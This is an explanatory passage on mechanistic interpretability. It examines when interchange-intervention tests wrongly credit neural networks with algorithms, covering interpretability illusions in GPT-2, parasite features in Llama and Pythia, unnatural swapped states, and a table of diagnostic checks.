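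The problem also occurs beyond XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, and they counted only circuits, not interpretations of the neurons.

The tests still rule out many candidates. Most algorithms one could think of don't compute XOR, many subgraphs fail to reproduce it, and in some networks the search found no valid explanation. But many explanations passed here even though the maps were quite limited and could only assign values to groups of neurons, so restricting the map, the obvious defence against the theorem, was not enough to exclude them.

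### Keeping the map simple

A rotation can't assign an arbitrary answer to each swap, so the proof doesn't work for linear maps. There is also reason to expect linear maps to be the right ones, because a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which makes linearly encoded information easy for later layers to use. Later layers may also be able to use information encoded nonlinearly, since several layers together can compute complicated functions.

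Researchers disagree about how often language models store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no such variable in a large pretrained language model, although the small recurrent networks that store tokens at different orders of magnitude are a clear example of non-linear storage. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linear. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation could align that plane with two coordinates, and copying both would change the day. Geiger and colleagues therefore count the circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The search for such a rotation would fail only if the network mixed the day with something else in the same plane.

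A method that assumes variables are linear can't test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the linear maps' scores followed Pythia's accuracy, but admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The maps' scores also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which may mean the maps had learned part of the task themselves. And linearity doesn't guarantee a genuine match, since *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports linear maps that fit spurious features.

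Another option is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. We would then prefer an algorithm that scores 95% with a nearly linear map to one that scores 100% with an eight-layer network as the map. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Besides the control with random labels, they proposed plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

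We would also need to decide how to measure complexity. Counting parameters seems a poor measure, since even a rotation can have millions of entries. It is unclear how large a gain in IIA would justify adding a layer to the map.

Comparing each score with the score on a random network avoids some of these difficulties. The rotation's score rises as a Pythia model learns, so we can use it to study what training achieved, but we can't use an eight-layer map's score this way if the map gets 100% on both trained and untrained models. This comparison can show that a map is too powerful, but it can't identify the right one, because a network might really use a complicated code that only a complicated map can find.

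### Does the match hold for new inputs?

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because it contains a separate answer for every swap. A map trained on one set of examples is unlikely to contain the answers for others, so we could require the match to hold on inputs that were not used to find the map.

This requirement rules out the match for the first object's identity, which was nearly perfect on 1,000 training examples but no better than chance on new ones. It also rules out some of the false matches in language models. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low.

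But the new inputs have to differ enough from those used to train the map. The scores of over 80% for random networks and 100% for random Pythia models came from examples not used to train the maps, but these were of the same kind as the training examples, so a map that had learned the task for familiar names could pass. The Alpaca experiments made the test harder by changing the task, and the random network failed it.

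No rule sets how different the new inputs should be. If a network uses a real but narrow mechanism, such as one that works only for common English names, a correct explanation will fail on unusual names. A low score could also mean the map had too little training data. Conversely, a large enough map with enough varied data might learn the whole task and generalise well, even on a network that doesn't do the task. The test is also impossible when no new inputs exist, as with XOR.

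### When is a match an explanation?

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are instead willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm it can match, however strange the map. On one influential view, a causal explanation shows how to control something and what would happen if things were different. Even the map in the proof does this, because it specifies which activations to set to get the algorithm's predicted output. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

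They consider whether the idea of representation could separate good matches from bad ones. On the account they use, part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information in its task, and the part can sometimes be wrong about the property. The second equality gate represents "inputs three and four are equal" in this sense. If we force it to 1 when those inputs differ, it is wrong, and so is the output.

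But we often decide what an internal variable represents by looking at its causal role. If a strange map gives a variable the right causal role, the variable also seems to represent the right thing. To reject the map because of what the network represents, we would first need a way to determine that without relying on causal role.

Allowing for mistakes by the network causes a further problem. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one unusual pair, which it treats as equal. We would like to say that it represents equality and makes a mistake, but a variable that means "equal, or this particular pair" would fit the network perfectly. To prefer the simpler explanation, we have to accept a slightly less accurate fit.

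Geiger and colleagues therefore put more weight on prediction. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as to explain the behaviour we have already observed. They imagine a child who can look at two shapes and two faces and tell whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as he or she can tell up from down. If the child failed, we would conclude that he or she had learned something narrower.

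For an explanation to support such predictions, the network itself has to match the new input to the same variable. The map in the proof can't help, because it needs a new entry for every new input. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables and then predicted whether a model would answer correctly on changed versions of a task. One version gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The model usually answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the right variable.

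This is a better test than a high IIA alone, because it predicts something the network does without our help. But we can't use it to decide in advance which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues say that the variables should be "native" to how the system works, and that we may need to know how it learns to find them. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. An algorithm could therefore be a good explanation for one purpose but not for another.

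### Do we need a single explanation?

It is sometimes harmless for a network to have more than one description. The circuit of equality gates and the table of 16 correct answers both describe the thirteen-variable network, but they don't conflict, because they give different amounts of detail and suit different purposes.

The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are harder to reconcile, because they have the same purpose and a similar level of detail. In one explanation, a neuron may compute whether both bits are 1, while in another the same neuron computes whether at least one is. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss a completely different algorithm. They suggest testing explanations by several standards at once and requiring each explanation to account for the parts of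 the network it leaves out. They don't claim this would always leave only one explanation.

The algorithm that explains a network may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which seem to describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms correctly predict the effects of every intervention we care about, we can use either to control the network.

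The choice between algorithms matters when they lead to different predictions about something we haven't tested. Our two ways of pairing four inputs gave the same answers for bits but different answers for shapes. A researcher who had tested only bits could reasonably keep both explanations, but would need to find out which was right before relying on either for shapes. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues is one way to do this for interventions.

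## Can a wrong explanation pass the test?

A rotation, unlike an arbitrary map, can't store a separate answer for every swap, and testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their examples. But a wrong explanation can pass even with both safeguards. A swap puts the network in a new state, which can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

### Two neurons that do nothing

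Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. We can see how it works in a small network adapted from theirs, which returns its input x unchanged. The input goes straight to the output, and the network also has a layer of two neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, y = x + 2h₂.

The first neuron is disconnected, meaning it changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. We could delete both and the network would work as before.

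Suppose someone proposes that this layer holds a variable that stores x and determines the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the output after a swap should be 5. We rotate the layer by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to h₁ + h₂ and the other to h₁ − h₂. The sum and the difference are both 1 in the base run and both 5 in the source run. If we copy only the sum from the source run into the base run, the layer has a sum of 5 and a difference of 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 1 + 4 = 5, as predicted.

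| What we copy from the source | h₁, h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0 | 1 |
| h₁ only | 5, 0 | 1 |
| h₂ only | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | 5, 0 | 1 |
| Their sum | 3, 2 | 5 |

This works for every pair of inputs, so the proposal has an IIA of 100%.

If we plot h₁ horizontally and h₂ vertically, every ordinary state lies on the horizontal axis. Copying the sum moves the base state two units right and two units up. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determines how far the state moves, and the upward part of the movement changes the output. Copying either neuron's value alone would not change the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions, as in this example, has the largest effect.

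### The same pattern in GPT-2

The MLPs of a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden activation space therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in the names task, where the name movers receive information from earlier heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a single direction for this position in the residual stream after layer 8, which the information has to pass through, and another in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important.

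They then copied each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This should make the model choose the wrong name. The first column of results shows how much the copying reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
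| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction works in all three versions. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so here the researchers removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

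These results don't come from memorised examples, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so training can't have stored the position in them.

They also found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain the earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing an MLP that doesn't seem to store it.

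### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a correct explanation look like an illusion. They use the original version of the toy network, in which the direct route is a third neuron in the same layer, with h₃ = x and y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron is therefore the obvious place to find x.

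But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we copy using only this remaining part, the output for a base of 1 and a source of 5 is 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it fails the test.

This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the result even worse. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the layer has only one output and the effective parts of the two directions therefore differ only in length. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with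 or without rescaling.

We can rewrite 2h₂ as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂). The sum then carries x to the output, but subtracting the difference contributes −x and cancels it. A swap that copies only the sum breaks this cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between correct and illusory directions is artificial in their toy network, since rotating its hidden layer exchanges their roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components. For this reason, our two-neuron version keeps the direct route outside the layer. In that version, removing the disconnected part leaves only h₂, and the effect disappears.

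Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The other measure can be large even when the answer hasn't changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction in preference is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer. The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer, because that experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, with a small model that only returned the source's answer.

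Both groups get nearly the same results for the names task. Wu and colleagues report an IIA of 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. The two groups disagree about what the MLP direction shows. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of the network's representations, which naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues think almost every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and find it implausible that all these MLPs have two large routes that cancel each other.

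The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on this point. The MLP direction is the wrong explanation of how GPT-2 normally passes on the position, because copying the whole MLP doesn't pass it on. But Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't illusory just because it has a disconnected part. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, so the two sides may have moved closer.

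### Gender and verbs

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes a more general way to pass the test. Imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, writing "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter". We add a neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

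Suppose someone wrongly proposes that the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender, with "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". A map can still combine the new neuron with the direction the model uses for singular and plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the model towards "are".

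This combination needs two directions. Inputs with different values of the proposed variable separate along the discriminating direction, and moving along the steering direction changes the output in the proposed way. The result is a parasite feature if the learned map connects the two directions but the network doesn't. The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant, since the model here uses it whenever a subject is plural. The discriminating direction doesn't have to be disconnected either, since a real model could use gender information to choose between "he" and "she" without using it to choose a verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case.

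They admit that it is hard to define exactly when two directions are unconnected. As evidence, they accept either that the concepts are unrelated, like gender and number, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect the other's influence on the output.

### When a linear map can join them

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three assumptions:

- **Steering.** Far enough in one direction, the network always gives the output for one value of the variable, and far enough in the opposite direction, the output for the other value.
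- **Discrimination.** Inputs with different values of the variable lie on opposite sides of a gap.
- **Separation.** The gap is wide compared with the variation among inputs that share a value. The two directions also can't be parallel.

For any invertible linear map, copying one coordinate changes the base state h_b to

h = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b))w,

where h_s is the source state. The direction r measures the difference between the two states, and w determines how the base state moves. The map can use different directions for r and w. It can therefore measure a difference in gender and move the state towards a plural verb.

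A more realistic example is a network that adds two-digit numbers, with a variable that records whether the last digits produce a carry. Suppose one coordinate is between 1 and 1.2 if there is a carry, and between −1.2 and −1 if there isn't. A second coordinate normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Pushing it above 0.5 raises the network's answer by ten, and pushing it below −0.5 lowers the answer by ten.

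We choose a map that copies the first coordinate from the source and moves the second by half the change in the first. If only the source has a carry, the second coordinate rises by at least 1, to 0.9 or more, and the answer goes up by ten. If both inputs have a carry, the second coordinate moves by at most 0.1 and the answer stays the same. The network passes every swap, although nothing in it connects the two coordinates.

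A rotation has less freedom because r and w must be the same direction. It can turn at most half the difference in one coordinate into movement along the other. That is enough in this example, but if the first coordinate were half as large, some swaps would move the second coordinate only to 0.4, and the answer wouldn't change. A general linear map could compensate by amplifying the movement. The theorem for rotations therefore requires a wider gap between the two groups of inputs and limits how much states within each group vary along the steering direction.

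Both theorems also require the network to already give the small model's answers in ordinary runs, a condition the paper doesn't state. Checking those runs would therefore expose the gender example and the untrained networks that seemed to match the names algorithm. But it wouldn't expose a false carry variable in a network that adds correctly.

### Finding parasites in real models

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the layer, applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates, and copies one of them. They tested the map on held-out examples and compared it with a plain rotation.

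In Pythia-1b, the slightly richer map used a subject's gender to change the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found what looked like a carry variable, which rotations had largely failed to find in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Plain rotations did much worse in both cases. The carry variable could still be real, because the network might store it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. Three further experiments addressed this possibility.

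Llama normally gets 99.1% of the additions right, and it still got 98.8% right with the subspace's two coordinates removed. Removing random pairs of coordinates instead gave an average of 99.12%. About 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry, so removing the subspace should have caused far more mistakes if Llama relied on it for the carry.

This is strong evidence that Llama can answer correctly without the subspace, but it doesn't prove that Llama never uses it. Later layers may compensate for the loss, as the backup name movers do, or Llama may store the carry in more than one place. Measuring accuracy also can't detect changes in confidence too small to change an answer. The small drop may be real, because 98.8% is below the average for random subspaces by about two and a half times the reported variation (0.13 points).

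The researchers moved states to points across the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. All the ordinary states lay in the middle, where the answer didn't change. The researchers saw the same pattern for gender and verbs. By contrast, in ordinary subject-verb agreement, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms, as we would expect of a variable that the model uses.

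They also trained the map to use the carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition does this, yet the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Its success with ten is therefore very weak evidence for the explanation. This seems to me the most damaging of the three results, because it doesn't depend on how we interpret the removed subspace.

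Parasites also occur outside these two tasks. In sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the map used the topic, food or entertainment, to change Llama's judgement of whether the sentiment was positive. The swaps multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by about 37. Swaps between sentences on the same topic also changed the probabilities, because training rewarded swaps that made that topic's label more likely.

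Rotations may also produce false matches. On gender and verbs, the richer map outperformed a rotation in Qwen2-1.5b, but the two did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasites there. They also note that a false match doesn't rule out a real variable elsewhere, so Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly.

### States the network never reaches

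In the two-neuron example, every ordinary state has h₂ = 0, and the swap worked by setting h₂ to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that swaps often produce unnatural states like this. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into the state (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. With enough swaps, some states will land outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

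The paper also found that three common methods move a language model's activations away from their normal distribution: adding an average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. Some studies go much further on purpose and multiply a feature by as much as 15.

An unnatural state can be harmless. In our example, changing h₁ from 1 to 3 doesn't matter, because h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing a number from 1 to 3 also wouldn't matter if later layers used only its sign. The change to h₂ does matter, because it activates a route that is normally inactive. An unnatural state might also have side effects that the test doesn't measure, such as changing how the model would respond in a different context.

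Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim we are testing. A change that later layers cancel out doesn't affect a claim about the final output, but it could undermine a claim about the layers in between. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty for unnatural states to DAS's training. On the price-comparison task from the Alpaca experiments, this kept swapped states closer to ordinary ones without making the swaps less successful. A modified version also made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks.

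Keeping states natural would rule out the two-neuron illusion, but not every parasite. If a swap moves "The man" to a state that the model normally reaches for a plural subject, the state itself looks normal even though the model reached it in the wrong way.

### A variable that accompanies the cause

Avoiding unnatural states can also hide an error. The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. In a simple version, the model ignores x₂ and copies x₁ to an intermediate variable and then to the output. The proposed explanation has one input, one intermediate variable and one output, and we map its input to x₂.

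This explanation gives the right output on both allowed inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). It also correctly predicts what happens when we fix the intermediate variable. But it is wrong about the cause of the output, because it uses x₂, which only accompanies the real cause. If we later use the input (1, 0), the model returns 1 and the explanation predicts 0.

We could expose the mistake by changing x₂ alone, but that would create an input that we agreed never occurs. The post's definition requires interventions only on intermediate variables, and the post suggests that similar definitions, including one by Geiger and colleagues, have the same problem.

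One commenter replied that an explanation always depends on a choice of inputs. However well the explanation fits those inputs, we can construct another model that behaves the same way on them but differently on a new one. The author agreed, but said the main problem was that the explanation already misdescribes how the model works on the original two inputs. Another commenter suggested attaching the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. The author answered that this would make its predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism.

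I think the condition is still worth stating, so that users know when to stop trusting the explanation. But we can state it only if we notice that the two inputs always agree, as size and colour did in Khanzadeh and colleagues' images of digits.

### Which check catches which mistake?

| Check | Sign of a false match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ordinary runs | The network's answers differ from the small model's | Can't expose a false variable if the network does the task correctly |
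| Remove the disconnected part of a direction | The swap loses most of its effect | Can reject a correct direction, and misses parasites that use information with some other role |
| Remove the whole subspace | The network still does the task | A backup can make a real variable look unnecessary |
| Plot the landscape | Inputs separate in one direction and outputs change in another | Hard to do beyond two dimensions |
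| Check that states are typical | Swaps produce unusual activations | Flags harmless changes, and misses parasites that lead to familiar states |
| Run control tasks | The same method also finds variables that make no sense | Shows that the method is too flexible, not which matches are real |
| Separate inputs that always agree | The explanation fails on the new combinations | Someone has to suspect the right pair |

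Some of these checks conflict. Removing a subspace often creates an unusual state, so damage to the network's performance doesn't prove that the network normally uses the subspace. But changing x₂ alone in the puzzle is informative because it creates an unusual combination. A researcher therefore can't simply reject every test that leaves the normal range of activations.

Control tasks avoid this difficulty because they use the same kind of swap as the original test and change only the answer the map has to produce. They also take little computing time. Training the carry map for one layer of Llama took 95 minutes on a single graphics chip, so a study that reports a high score for adding ten could also report the score for adding seven.
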